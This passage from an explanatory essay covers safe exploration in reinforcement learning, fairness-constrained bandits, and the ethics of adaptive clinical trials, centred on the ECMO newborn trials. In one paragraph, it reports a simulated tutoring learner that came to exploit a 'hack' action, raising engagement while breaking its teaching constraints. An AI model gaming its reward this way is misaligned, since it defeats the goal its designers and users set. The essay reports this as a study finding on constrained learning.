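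But the expectation averages over people as well as over chance. Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 patients with either a risky drug that harms 10% of those who take it or an alternative that harms nobody. A 1% limit on expected harm allows the hospital to give the risky drug to 100 patients.

| Who gets the risky drug | Risk for a group of 100 | Risk for the other 900 | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
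| Everyone has a 10% chance of it | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| All 100 members of the group | 10% | None | 1% |

Both policies meet the limit, and the algorithm may well choose the second. If the risky drug brings even slightly more reward for members of the group than for anyone else, the policy with the highest total reward gives it only to them.

The definition allows several constraints, so a designer could set a separate 1% limit on harm for each group. But checking such a limit takes a lot of data. If 100 members of a group have taken a drug and none has suffered harm, the true harm rate could still be about 3%. Ruling out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 patients with no cases of harm, and a small group may not have that many.

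*SB-TRPO* (2025) argues for setting the limit at zero in safety-critical work, because any positive limit permits some harm and rests on an arbitrary idea of acceptable risk. A zero limit would also solve the problem of averaging, since harm scores that are never negative can average zero only if everyone's score is zero. But the limit describes the policy the system should end up with, and the paper reports that learning required some violations. The amount ranged from well below 1 on simple tasks to around 17 on the hardest navigation tasks.

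### Putting a price on harm

The most common way to enforce the limit is the Lagrangian method, which adds a price $\lambda$ for each unit of expected cost. Writing $J(\pi)$ for the expected reward and $J_C(\pi)$ for the expected cost, the algorithm maximises

$$J(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr).$$

The algorithm raises $\lambda$, the penalty on harm, when harm is above the limit and lowers it when harm is below. The final policy can be safe, but the method doesn't protect the people it learns from, because it raises the penalty only after they have suffered more harm than the limit allows.

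*MC-CPO* (2026) shows this pattern in a simulated tutoring system whose reward was student engagement. One available action, which the paper labels a "hack", raised engagement but broke the teaching constraints. A learner without limits came to use it almost all the time and broke the constraints in nearly every episode (one complete run). A learner that adjusted $\lambda$ broke the constraints at first, but its violation rate then fell to near zero. Its reward settled at 0.600, compared with 0.999 for the unlimited learner. Filtering out forbidden actions only when evaluating the finished policy left training exactly as unsafe as having no limit.

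Constrained policy optimisation, the method of Achiam and colleagues, tries to keep every intermediate policy close to the limit. It changes the policy in small steps. Before each step, it uses results from the current policy to estimate the new policy's cost, and it considers only new policies whose estimated cost is within the limit. The estimate is reliable only for policies similar to the current one, so the algorithm also caps the size of the step at $\delta$, a measure of the average difference between the two policies. The new policy's expected cost is then at most

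$$d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon_C$ is the most that one step under the new policy could change the expected cost in any state.

This protects people during learning better than a penalty does, but the guarantee can be very weak. With $\gamma$ = 0.99, $\delta$ = 0.01 and $\epsilon_C$ = 0.01, the second term is 14. If the cost is a probability of harm, which can't exceed 1, the bound doesn't rule anything out. This is the worst case, and typical errors should be much smaller. Achiam and colleagues also describe an update that would satisfy the limit exactly, but its steps would be too small to be practical. Both versions limit only the average cost across people.

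### Exploring outwards from what is known to be safe

A more cautious approach begins with a few states that are known to be safe and adds others only when there is evidence about them. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, assume that similar states are similarly safe. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, measures safety in the states it visits and uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts values at untested points and gives a margin of uncertainty for each prediction. It counts an untested state $s$ as safe if some state $s'$ that it already trusts satisfies

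$$l(s') - L\,d(s, s') \ge h.$$

Here $l(s')$ is the lowest plausible safety value at $s'$, $d(s,s')$ is the distance between states $s$ and $s'$, $L$ is the most that safety can change per unit of distance, and $h$ is the minimum acceptable value. Suppose a patient's blood pressure must stay at or above 90. If it is at least 98 on a dose of 10 mg, and each extra milligram lowers it by at most 2 points, doses up to 14 mg are safe to try. Results at 14 mg may justify trying higher doses.

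SafeMDP visits a state only if the state is safe and there is a safe way to get there and back. Turchetta and colleagues tested these conditions on a simulated rover exploring a 120-by-70-metre map of real Martian terrain, which included a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. A version that ignored the way back soon got stuck. One that ignored slopes and one that moved at random both attempted climbs or descents that could have damaged the rover. SafeMDP avoided the crater and explored more than 80% of the area it could safely reach.

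This method protects people during learning if its assumptions hold. The proof assumes the operator knows where each action leads and how quickly safety can change between neighbouring states. Even on the Martian map, the researchers had to tune the model, and they used narrower safety margins than the proof requires. The rate of change may also differ between people. A drug that lowers most patients' blood pressure by 2 points per milligram may lower someone else's by 6.

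The method can also neglect some patients. If the initial evidence covers only adults with healthy kidneys, the algorithm can offer new treatments to similar adults first. Patients who differ greatly from them have to wait until the safe set grows to include them, which may never happen.

### Overriding dangerous actions

A shield is a separate program that blocks the learner's dangerous actions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), the operator writes safety rules in a formal language that can refer to the order of events, and an algorithm turns them into a shield. The shield works from the first action and needs no information about how the learner makes decisions. In most of the paper's tests, learners with a shield also performed better than those without one.

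However, someone has to supply at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe in which situations. The paper argues that this is unavoidable when safety depends on the situation. For a hospital, the model might include known drug interactions and maximum doses. It would not include undiscovered side effects, and finding those is often the reason for exploring.

If no model exists, the system can try to learn one. Entezami and colleagues first let a simulated agent collide freely with a moving obstacle for 4,000 practice episodes on a small grid. They used the results to train a classifier to recognise states from which a collision is possible within two steps. On larger grids, the agent explored as usual until the classifier detected danger, then switched to a fixed safe policy of waiting or moving out of the way. This substantially reduced collisions, although the classifier was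 not perfect, with an accuracy of 92%. The method requires a place to practise where mistakes do no harm, and no such place exists for a system that learns by treating patients.

In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained a system to recognise danger without a separate practice phase. The system's "critic" is a neural network that estimates the probability that an action will eventually lead to a catastrophic failure. They trained it to overestimate this probability, especially for actions it had little data on. Before acting, the system proposes an action and checks the critic's estimate. If the estimate is above a threshold, the system proposes another, up to 100 times. If none passes, it takes the action with the lowest estimate.

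They tested this on five simulated tasks, including a robot arm pushing a block without toppling it and a four-legged robot learning to walk without falling. The critic reduced catastrophic failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods, and the robots performed about as well or better. But the robots still failed quite a few times early in training, even with the permitted failure rate set to zero. The failure rate fell below the permitted level only after about 500 episodes. Bharadhwaj and colleagues say that some failures are inevitable, because the critic can learn what failure is only by observing it.

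If each episode were a person, most of that harm would fall on the first few hundred people. The paper's long-run guarantee allows the same pattern. If the operator gradually tightens the limit, total failures after $T$ steps are at most on the order of $\sqrt{T}$. If failures grew at exactly that rate, the first 1% of steps would contain 10% of them.

### A limit for each patient

*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* gives an RL system the same kind of exploration budget that Wu and colleagues' rule gives a bandit algorithm. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, object that such an algorithm can use its whole budget in one episode, which in a hospital may be one patient's entire course of treatment. They therefore limit the loss in each episode.

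Their rule adds up how much each action is worse than the baseline. Let $V_\tau(s_\tau)$ be the reward that the baseline would be expected to bring from step $\tau$ onwards, and $Q_\tau(s_\tau, a_\tau)$ the expected reward from taking action $a_\tau$ now and following the baseline afterwards. With high probability, every episode must satisfy

$$\sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \max\{V_\tau(s_\tau) - Q_\tau(s_\tau, a_\tau),\, 0\} \le \eta$$

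at every step $t$, where $\eta$ is the exploration budget for one episode. Good actions count as zero, so they can't offset bad ones. The algorithm explores until its estimate of this sum passes $\eta/2$, then follows the baseline for the rest of the episode. For example, if $\eta$ is 2 and the first two actions may have lost 0.4 and 0.7, the patient gets the baseline from then on.

If exploration began on every patient's first day, the budget would often run out early, and the system would never learn about later stages of treatment. Xu and colleagues solve this by continuing one patient's exploration with another patient. If the first patient's exploration stops in a certain state, the next patient gets the baseline until reaching the same state, and exploration resumes there. A series of partial trials then gives the same information as one complete trial, and the burden is spread over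 several patients. The burden may still fall more often on patients who reach the states the system wants to learn about, such as those with complications, but no patient's expected loss from exploration can exceed the budget.

The baseline also improves, because the algorithm recalculates it from all the data after each episode. Once the system has found a better treatment, it can't give a later patient something much worse. The first patients have less protection, since their baseline may be poor.

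In a simulation of sepsis treatment based on hospital records, Xu and colleagues' algorithm learned at a similar rate to an ordinary UCB method for RL and to one with a budget for the total loss. It met the per-patient limit only "most of the time", but the other two methods broke it far more often. In a simulation of HIV treatment over 1,000 episodes, the best result with the tightest budget was 3.84 million on the simulator's reward scale. Epsilon-greedy learning reached 3.82 million, with many more violations.

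The guarantee relies on two strong assumptions. First, under any policy, the system must be able to move between any two states within half an episode on average. This excludes irreversible harm, such as a patient's death. Second, taking one bad action and then following the baseline must never lose more than half the budget, which excludes a fatal dose. The analysis also assumes that every episode starts in the same state. The method can therefore share out recoverable losses, but preventing irreversible ones requires something else, such as a shield.

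*Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) also studies per-episode limits, but compares each episode's expected reward with that of the baseline, so a good action can compensate for a bad one in the same episode.

### Recent results on harm during training

Since 2025, several papers have aimed to prevent safety violations throughout training. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) uses a shield that plans ahead to estimate which actions are safe, and compares it with four other methods, running each ten times.

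| Method | Training episodes with a violation | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RL | 4.6% | 959 |
| Avoiding irreversible actions | 4.0% | 968 |
| Learning to return to the start | 6.1% | 376 |
| Shield with perfect safety information | 0.0% | 782 |
| Shield that estimates safety | 0.0% | 843 |

The new shield prevented violations without advance information about which actions were safe, but it earned about 12% less reward than standard RL. Early in training, its estimates were rough and it cut episodes short much more often than the shield with perfect information. If each episode were a patient, the first patients would have been safe but would have had their treatment interrupted more often.

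Other work uses barriers, penalties that grow without bound as a policy approaches its safety limit. These turn the policy back before it breaks the limit, whereas the Lagrangian method raises its penalty only afterwards. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) adapts a standard RL algorithm to follow the path a barrier method would take. The paper reports that the adapted algorithm kept more closely to its limits than comparable methods and also earned more reward, so safety during training need not make the final policy worse.

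*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) applies barriers to training language models on people's judgments of their answers. It points out that developers may inspect or even deploy a model's intermediate versions, so a guarantee about the final version isn't enough. Its standard covers every policy that runs during training, including those used only to explore.

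That standard is stricter than the "zero violations" standard in some other papers. With high probability, the algorithm in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has no violations after an initial estimation phase, but any policy it runs during that phase may be unsafe. Total harm therefore stays below a fixed amount however long the system runs, but all of it falls on the people who happen to arrive during the estimation phase.

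### Refusing to deploy a policy without evidence

Another group of methods learns from existing records and releases a new policy only if there is strong evidence that it is acceptable. Philip Thomas and colleagues named these methods Seldonian algorithms, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. RobinHood, which Metevier and colleagues published in 2019, is a version for contextual bandits that can enforce many definitions of fairness. The operator expresses the chosen definition as a number that is zero or less when a policy is fair. For a bank that wants to approve men and women at similar rates, it could be

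$$g = \bigl|\,\text{men's approval rate} - \text{women's approval rate}\,\bigr| - \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest acceptable difference. The algorithm then does the following:

1. It divides the records into two parts.
2. It uses the first part to find the policy with the highest estimated reward among those that seem likely to pass a fairness test. At this stage it doubles its margins for error, because it hasn't yet seen the data for the test.
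3. It uses the second part to calculate the highest plausible value of $g$ for that policy.
4. If this value is zero or less, it returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

RobinHood keeps the probability of returning an unfair policy at or below a limit that the operator chooses, such as 5%. This guarantee often requires a lot of data, particularly on small groups. RobinHood can calculate its margins with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that makes few assumptions. The table shows the combined margin for the difference in approval rates when the second part of the records covers 1,000 people and the chance of error is 5%.

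| Men | Women | Margin on the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 13 points |
| 900 | 100 | 20 points |
| 950 | 50 | 26 points |

If the largest acceptable difference is 23 points, the last policy fails even if the observed approval rates are identical. The bank then keeps its old policy, which may be less fair than the one it rejected. RobinHood can use other statistical methods with smaller margins, but those methods require stronger assumptions about the data.

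Metevier and colleagues tested RobinHood on tutoring, lending and criminal recidivism. For the tutoring test, they had 2,581 people learn an invented mathematical operation from one of three tutorials and then answer ten questions. One tutorial gave men a clear definition and women a wrong one. They weighted the results to represent a population that was 80% male, so that an algorithm that optimized only for the average might choose the biased tutorial. Across the three tests, RobinHood found fair policies whose rewards were competitive with those of other algorithms.

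One of the lending tests allowed men's and women's approval rates to differ by up to 23 points. The other algorithms also soon began to produce fair policies, so this test doesn't show that the guarantee was needed. In a comparison with algorithms that learn as they go, which used a different definition of fairness, RobinHood returned an unfair policy in 5% of trials.

As with SEA, the guarantee covers deployment but not data collection. RobinHood could learn to avoid the biased tutorial only because some women had already received it.

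A NeurIPS reviewer of *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees* (2019), the RobinHood paper, objected to how heavily it relied on the word "fair". The reviewer saw its real contribution as a way to make a model satisfy chosen statistical properties. The objection is sound, since a policy that approved nobody would also have equal approval rates across groups.

*Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) criticises RobinHood on more practical grounds, arguing that its search method is hard to use on large datasets and that its guarantee can make it too cautious. The paper's method instead addresses differences between groups' rewards while optimising the policy. Its example is a real system that reminds people to collect their prescriptions. Choosing messages only to raise the overall collection rate widened the difference between two groups. The paper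 is one of the few on limits for separate groups, and it concerns one-off choices made from past records. Methods that apply a separate safety limit to each group throughout RL training appear to be rare.

### How long does a fair learner take?

Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to guarantee fairness in every decision, including those made while the system is learning. They argue that a system that ignores unfairness while learning could badly mistreat the people it learns from, especially if it never stops learning. They also doubt that a designer could safely exempt even a small fraction of decisions, because those decisions might all affect the same small group. A limit on average harm likewise allows the harm to be concentrated on one small group.

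"Fairness in Reinforcement Learning" extends Joseph and colleagues' rule for bandits to actions with lasting effects. An algorithm may favour one action over another only if its long-term reward is higher, assuming the best possible choices afterwards. In the paper's main example, a firm decides which groups of applicants to recruit from, and its choices affect who applies in future. The rule would stop the firm from favouring one group unless hiring from it was better in the long run.

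With this rule, learning provably can take a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of states. The proof uses a chain of states with two actions, one that moves to the next state and one that goes back to the start. Every state gives a reward of 0.5, except the last, which may give 1. Until the algorithm has seen the last state, it can't tell whether moving forward is better, so it must choose between the two actions with equal probability. With 20 states, it has to move forward 19 times in a row by chance, which takes about a million steps on average, while an algorithm without the rule could get there in 19.

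Jabbari and colleagues then relaxed the rule to let the algorithm favour an action that is only slightly worse. Their algorithm, Fair-E³, needs time that grows much more slowly with the number of states, but still exponentially with $1/(1-\gamma)$, roughly the number of steps ahead the system looks. With two actions, this factor is about 1,000 when the system looks 10 steps ahead and about $10^{30}$ when it looks 100. They prove that no algorithm can avoid exponential growth of this kind.

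These results are for the worst case, and many real problems are easier than the chain. But the results show that lasting effects worsen the conflict between fairness to the arms and fairness to patients, because the system would have to keep choosing at random between treatments until it had learned their long-term effects.

### What can simulations show about people?

Most of the evidence that these methods reduce harm comes from simulated robots, grids and patients. Simulations are useful for comparing methods and finding faults. If an algorithm breaks its limit hundreds of times with a simulated robot, nobody should try it on patients. But success with a simulated robot is weaker evidence that an algorithm is safe for patients, because the tests leave out some of the main difficulties of learning from people.

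One difficulty is delay. A simulator reports a failure as soon as the robot falls, so the algorithm can adjust before the next episode. If a drug's side effect takes six months to appear and a hospital starts treating 100 new patients a week, about 2,600 people will have started treatment before the first result arrives. During that time, a safety critic would have no examples of harm to learn from, and a Lagrangian method would not increase its penalty for harm.

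It can also be hard to say what counts as success. It is easy to check whether a robot has toppled a block, but a hint that helps a student answer today's question may not help the student learn. Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues (2025) studied an online tutoring system that learns which help to give after a wrong answer. Using data from a million students, they assessed 43,000 forms of help and found trade-offs between policies designed for different outcomes. An operator who limits one kind of harm may therefore allow more of another.

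People also differ in ways that a simulated robot doesn't. *Get a Head Start: On-Demand Pedagogical Policy Selection in Intelligent Tutoring* points out that different groups of students can benefit from different teaching policies. Its method identifies these groups from past and early results and chooses a policy for each. This improved learning significantly in a study of a probability tutor that had been used in classrooms for over eight years.

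Even a limit on every decision can fail if the system doesn't record a difference that affects risk. Suppose a treatment harms 0.5% of most patients but 5.5% of the 10% who have an unrecorded genetic variant. The average risk is 1%, so a shield, a critic or a per-patient limit based on that average would allow the treatment for everyone. More data would only make the estimate of the average more precise. To find the problem, the operator would have to compare outcomes between patients with and without the variant, which can't happen until somebody suspects that the variant matters and starts recording it.

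## What have adaptive clinical trials shown about learning on patients?

Most clinical trials fix each patient's odds of getting each treatment in advance, often at 50:50. Response-adaptive randomisation changes the odds as results come in, so that later patients are more likely to get the treatment that is doing better. Thompson proposed this for medicine in 1933. In *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2020) say they think it was the first adaptive trial design. Software companies have readily adopted his method, now called Thompson sampling, but doctors rarely use it. A 1980s trial of a treatment for newborns helps to explain why.

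### Equipoise and informed consent

Equipoise is uncertainty about which of two treatments is better. A doctor who has no reason to prefer either can choose at random without knowingly putting any patient at a disadvantage. Such a doctor isn't exploring, because neither treatment looks worse.

That kind of uncertainty rarely lasts, because after 20 patients one treatment usually looks at least slightly better. In 1987 Benjamin Freedman proposed a looser standard, clinical equipoise, which requires only that experts honestly disagree about the treatments. It permits some exploration, because doctors who favour one treatment can keep randomising patients while the profession remains divided.

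Some critics say that adaptive odds break equipoise, because once the odds reach 80:20, the trial favours one treatment but still gives the other to a fifth of its patients. Robertson and colleagues answer that experts can disagree without splitting evenly, so unequal odds are compatible with clinical equipoise. Some statisticians raise the harder objection that if the evidence is strong enough to make equal odds unethical, the trial should stop randomising altogether.

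To give informed consent to exploration, patients or their parents must understand and accept that treatment will be assigned at random and, in an adaptive trial, that the odds will change. Robertson and colleagues point out that many patients struggle to understand ordinary trials, and that even statisticians find the properties of adaptive algorithms hard to grasp. Full disclosure can also conflict with confidentiality, because a patient who learns that the current odds are 80:20 also learns which treatment is ahead, and trials normally keep that secret.

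### One infant on conventional treatment

Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) is a form of life support for patients whose lungs have failed. A machine draws blood from the body, adds oxygen and returns it, which gives the lungs time to recover. By the early 1980s, Robert Bartlett's team at the University of Michigan had reported results for 55 dying newborns treated with ECMO, of whom 56% survived. The team wanted a randomised trial but was reluctant to withhold a possibly lifesaving treatment from half the infants.

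Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues (1985), in *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure*, describe their solution, a rule called randomised play-the-winner. It works like an urn that starts with one ball for ECMO and one for conventional treatment:

1. For each infant, someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and gives the infant that treatment.
2. If the infant survives, the urn gains a ball for the same treatment. If the infant dies, it gains a ball for the other one.
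3. When one treatment has gained ten balls, randomisation stops and every later infant gets that treatment.

By the team's criteria, every infant in the trial had at least an 80% risk of dying. The first got ECMO and survived. The second got conventional treatment and died, which raised the odds of the next infant being assigned to ECMO to 3 to 1. The next eight were all randomly assigned to ECMO and survived. That ended the randomisation, and two more infants then got ECMO and survived. In total, all 11 infants who got ECMO survived, and the one who got conventional treatment died.

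"Survived" here means the infant left hospital alive. Three of the 11 died later, including one who had a brain haemorrhage during ECMO that caused severe damage.

The lopsided allocation was unsurprising under this design. If ECMO always works and conventional treatment always fails, the first infant has a 1 in 2 chance of conventional treatment, the second 1 in 3, and so on down to 1 in 11 for the tenth. On average, only two of the ten get conventional treatment, and there is a 36% chance that at most one does. Bartlett and colleagues wrote afterwards that it would have been better to start with two or three pairs of balls. Three pairs would have cut the 36% chance to 13%.

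The team asked for consent only after the draw, and only from the parents of infants who had drawn ECMO. It argued that consent was necessary only for the new treatment, and that asking earlier would present distraught families with options they couldn't fully understand. This may have spared some parents distress, but it also meant the parents of the infant who died had no say in a draw that ruled out ECMO for their child.

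### More infants in more trials

Bartlett and colleagues concluded that their study proved ECMO improved survival, but other doctors disagreed. *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit* (Ware, 1989) recounts that critics noted the one infant on conventional treatment had been the sickest in the study. Another hospital had also reported that all 15 of its infants with a similar condition survived on modified conventional treatment.

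The trial's statistical aim was another weakness. Its designers wanted a high probability of picking the better treatment if survival rates differed by at least 40 percentage points, and ten infants were enough for that. But the design always picked one of the two treatments, so it would pick the new one half the time even if it was no better than the old one.

The case for ECMO therefore relied on older records from Michigan, which suggested that more than 90% of such infants had died before ECMO was introduced there. Ware and medical colleagues at two Harvard hospitals thought this was too little evidence to justify routine use. In their own records for 1982 and 1983, 11 of 13 comparable infants had died on conventional treatment. They designed a second trial that gave each infant an equal chance of either treatment until four had died in one group, then gave all later infants the other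 treatment.

The fourth death on conventional treatment came after 19 infants had entered the trial. All nine infants on ECMO had survived. The next 20 infants got ECMO, and 19 survived.

| Trial | Deaths on conventional treatment | Deaths on ECMO |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 1985 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 11 |
| Boston, 1989, while randomising | 4 of 10 | 0 of 9 |
| Boston, 1989, afterwards | none treated | 1 of 20 |
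| UK, 1996 | 54 of 92 | 30 of 93 |

The Boston death rate on conventional treatment was 40%, less than half the 85% in the hospitals' own records. One likely reason, which Ware acknowledges, is that the researchers had searched those records for a subgroup with high mortality. This is strong evidence for the critics of the first trial, because a comparison with old records would have made ECMO look considerably better than it was.

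The statistician Donald Berry drew the opposite conclusion in a comment published with Ware's paper. He argued that the Michigan infants were generally sicker than the Boston ones, that the earlier evidence was already ample, and that randomising anyone to conventional treatment in the second trial was therefore unethical.

The Boston infants faced different risks even though they all had the same chance of being assigned conventional treatment. Of the ten who received it, five were born at the trial hospitals, and all five survived. The other five were transferred from elsewhere, and four of them died. Four transferred infants got ECMO during the same phase, and they all survived. These numbers are too small to prove much, but they suggest that being assigned conventional treatment was far more dangerous for transferred infants than for those born at the trial hospitals.

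A standard test on the 19 randomised infants gave a p-value of 0.054, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Ware also used a prior that didn't favour either treatment to calculate an 89% probability that ECMO was better and a 1% probability that it was worse. He considered further randomisation hard to defend. The last 20 infants had no comparison group, though the trial's medical report, *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation and conventional medical therapy in neonates* (1989), found that all the groups were similarly ill.

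Many doctors remained unconvinced. *Our study 20 years on* (Macrae and Field, 2016), written by two researchers from the later British trial, says that the poor quality of the two early American trials held back the wider use of ECMO. The British ECMO centres agreed to offer it to newborns only within a new trial, which enrolled 185 infants from 55 hospitals between 1993 and 1995. The trial randomly assigned each infant to either referral to an ECMO centre or continued conventional treatment.

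According to *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (1996), the organisers stopped the trial early, in November 1995, on the advice of an independent committee monitoring the data. The death rate was 32% in the ECMO group and 59% in the conventional group, and the benefit held regardless of diagnosis, severity or type of referral centre. If the conventional group had died at the ECMO group's rate, about 24 more infants would have lived.

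The Michigan rule gave conventional treatment to about four fewer infants than equal odds would have. The Boston and British trials then gave that treatment to 102 infants, of whom 58 died. Ten infants were probably too few to settle the question however the Michigan team divided them, so the rule was not the only reason for the later trials. With five in each group, three deaths on conventional treatment and none on ECMO would still have given a one-sided p-value of 0.08. British doctors also worried that ECMO survivors would be disabled, and only a larger trial with follow-up could answer that. Still, the Michigan results were easy to dismiss because only one infant had received conventional treatment. An allocation that protects patients in one trial can therefore leave more of the risk to patients in the next.

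### How much do participants gain?

After the ECMO controversy, trials made little use of adaptive odds for about 20 years. Supporters of adaptive odds still argue that they give more participants the better treatment, and simulations show that they usually do. Robertson and colleagues simulated trials of two treatments that work for 25% and 35% of patients, running each method 10,000 times. The larger trial size is 654 patients, the number a trial with equal odds needs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial "backfires" here if it gives more than 55% of patients the worse treatment.

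| Method | Successes, 200 patients | Backfires | Successes, 654 patients | Backfires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss for each patient | 60 | 6.9% | 196 | 0.5% |
| Thompson sampling | 65 | 13.7% | 220 | 4.2% |
| Tempered Thompson sampling | 63 | 3.8% | 210 | 1.0% |
| Rule designed to preserve power | 61 | 0.3% | 199 | 0.0% |
| Better treatment for everyone | 70 | 0% | 229 | 0% |

In the larger trial, Thompson sampling achieves 24 of the 33 extra successes that would be possible if doctors knew in advance which treatment was better. In the smaller trial, it doubles the chance of backfiring. In the unluckiest 2.5% of runs of the smaller trial, at least 191 of the 200 patients get the worse treatment.

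The tempered version reacts less strongly to early results. If $P$ is the current probability that the new treatment is better, the next patient gets it with probability

$$\frac{P^c}{P^c + (1-P)^c}.$$

Setting $c$ to 1 gives Thompson sampling, and setting it to 0 gives equal odds. In the version in the table, $c$ rises gradually from about 0 to 1/2. When $P$ is 90%, Thompson sampling assigns the new treatment 90% of the time, but setting $c$ to 1/2 assigns it 75% of the time.

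Backfiring is mainly a problem when the treatments are similar, in which case each mistake does less harm. When the better treatment worked for more than about 40% of patients, every adaptive method in the comparison was less likely to backfire than assigning patients by coin toss.

### What do future patients lose?

Critics most often complain that adaptive odds reduce a trial's power, or its chance of detecting a real difference. If few patients get one of the treatments, the estimate of its effect is poor, as happened in the Michigan trial.

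Equal odds don't always give the most power, however. When outcomes are either good or bad, the most powerful split assigns more patients to the treatment whose results vary more, which can be worse for participants. In the clinic where one treatment harms 2% of patients and the other 10%, that split would give 68% of patients the more harmful treatment.

Another rule minimises the number of bad outcomes for a given level of power. If the treatments succeed with probabilities $p_0$ and $p_1$, the share of patients who should get treatment 1 is

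$$\frac{\sqrt{p_1}}{\sqrt{p_0}+\sqrt{p_1}}.$$

The power-preserving rule in the table targets this share, which is 54% in that example. At the clinic, it would give the safer treatment to only 51% of patients, which shows that preserving power can leave very little room to protect participants.

The importance of statistical power depends on how many people will need the treatment after the trial. In the simulation with 654 patients, Thompson sampling produced 24 more successes than equal odds. Suppose future patients get the better treatment only if the trial detects the difference. With 24,000 future patients, losing one percentage point of power would then mean 24 fewer successes on average, which would cancel the gain. For a common disease, the interests of future patients outweigh those of patients in the trial. The case for adaptive odds is much stronger for a rare childhood cancer,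 where a large share of all patients may be in the trial.

Adaptive methods have more scope in trials with more than two treatments, because they can move patients away from several poor options, but the evidence is mixed. Robertson and colleagues cite simulations with three treatments in which a method designed to protect statistical power raised it by 2 to 4 percentage points. In simulations with five treatments, other common methods were much less likely to identify the better treatments than equal randomization was.

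### Drift over time

Adaptive trials can also give false positives if patients or their care change during the trial. Suppose treatments A and B are equally good, and 50 patients get each at first. By luck A is slightly ahead, so the trial gives A to 80 of the next 100 patients. By then hospital care has improved, and the recovery rate on both treatments has risen from 40% to 60%. Ignoring A's small early lead, the expected totals are as follows.

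| | First 100 patients | Next 100 patients | Overall recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 20 of 50 recover | 48 of 80 recover | 52% |
| Treatment B | 20 of 50 recover | 12 of 20 recover | 46% |

A looks 6 or 7 points better only because more of its patients arrived after care improved. If the odds of being assigned to each treatment had stayed equal, both would have had an overall rate of 50%.

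Robertson and colleagues report that Villar and others simulated this problem in trials with 100 patients. As the drift rose from zero to 24 percentage points, the false positive rate rose from 5% to almost 25% for a method that strongly favours participants' benefit, and from about 9% to almost 15% for a variant of Thompson sampling. It stayed close to 5% for a method designed to preserve statistical power.

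Statisticians can correct for drift with a re-randomisation test. They keep the patients' outcomes fixed, rerun the allocation rule thousands of times, and count how often a difference appears that is at least as large as the one observed in the trial. This controls false positives, but it can reduce power considerably.

### Do early patients get a worse deal?

Adaptive odds also put more risk on patients who enrol early. In the idealised version of the Michigan trial, the risk of getting conventional treatment fell from 50% for the first infant to 9% for the tenth. In the simulation with 654 patients, Thompson sampling gave 85% of patients the better treatment on average, but the first patient had only an even chance of getting it. People who can postpone treatment would do better to join such a trial late, so the least favourable odds go to those who can't wait.

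However, the first patients are no worse off than they would be in a trial that keeps the odds at 50:50, although they don't share in the improvement. This weakens the complaint, unless the adaptive trial also needs more patients to reach the same power. Stopping a trial early, as happened in the British ECMO trial, has a similar effect, because only patients who arrive after the decision benefit from it.

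Delayed results are a problem in adaptive trials too, because the odds of being assigned each treatment can't adjust until outcomes are known. Doctors usually knew an ECMO infant's outcome within days, but if a treatment takes a year to work and the trial recruits all its patients in six months, every patient is assigned using the starting odds.

### Platform trials

Some recent trials combine adaptive odds with other design changes. I-SPY 2, a breast cancer trial, tests several drugs at once and sets separate odds for patients with different biomarker signatures (combinations of measurable biological features). It drops drugs that do badly, moves promising ones on to further testing, and adds new ones. Robertson and colleagues say that I-SPY 2 and similar trials have shown that adaptive odds are practical, at least in cancer research. They also say that the main feature of I-SPY 2 is arguably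 its system for adding and removing drugs, so its success is limited evidence for the value of adaptive odds on their own.

Setting the odds separately for each signature also affects who bears the risk. Results for a rare signature accumulate slowly, so a larger share of the patients who have it enter the trial before the odds have moved much.

Another example is REMAP-CAP, a pneumonia trial that its investigators adapted during the pandemic to test COVID-19 treatments. Critics of adaptive odds expect drift mainly in long-running platform trials and infectious disease trials, and REMAP-CAP is both.

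### What regulators require

Regulators permit adaptive odds but are wary of them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance on adaptive trials in November 2019. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug companies agree on common standards, endorsed a draft guideline on 25 June 2025. The FDA released that draft for comment in September. ICH's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) says existing regional guidance remains valid until the final version is ready.

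The draft mainly concerns confirmatory trials, the late-stage trials that companies use to seek approval. It recognises that adaptive odds can expose fewer people to an inferior treatment, but describes bias from drift as perhaps the most serious concern. It also warns that assigning fewer patients to a less effective treatment could leave too little evidence about it, even though that treatment might be safe enough to have the better balance of benefit and risk.

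A company that wants to use adaptive odds would have to specify the rule in advance, justify it, and explain how it will control false positives and deal with drift. ICH suggests, as one option, changing the odds only once or a few times, then combining the results from each stage using weights fixed beforehand. The company should not be involved in changing the odds during the trial, because the new odds could reveal which treatment is ahead. The draft discourages rules that fix the next patient's treatment with certainty, since doctors who can predict the treatment may let it influence whom they enrol.

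The draft is more favourable to planned early stopping, which it says can expose fewer people to an inferior treatment while adding minimal uncertainty, if the rules are clear and an independent committee monitors the data.

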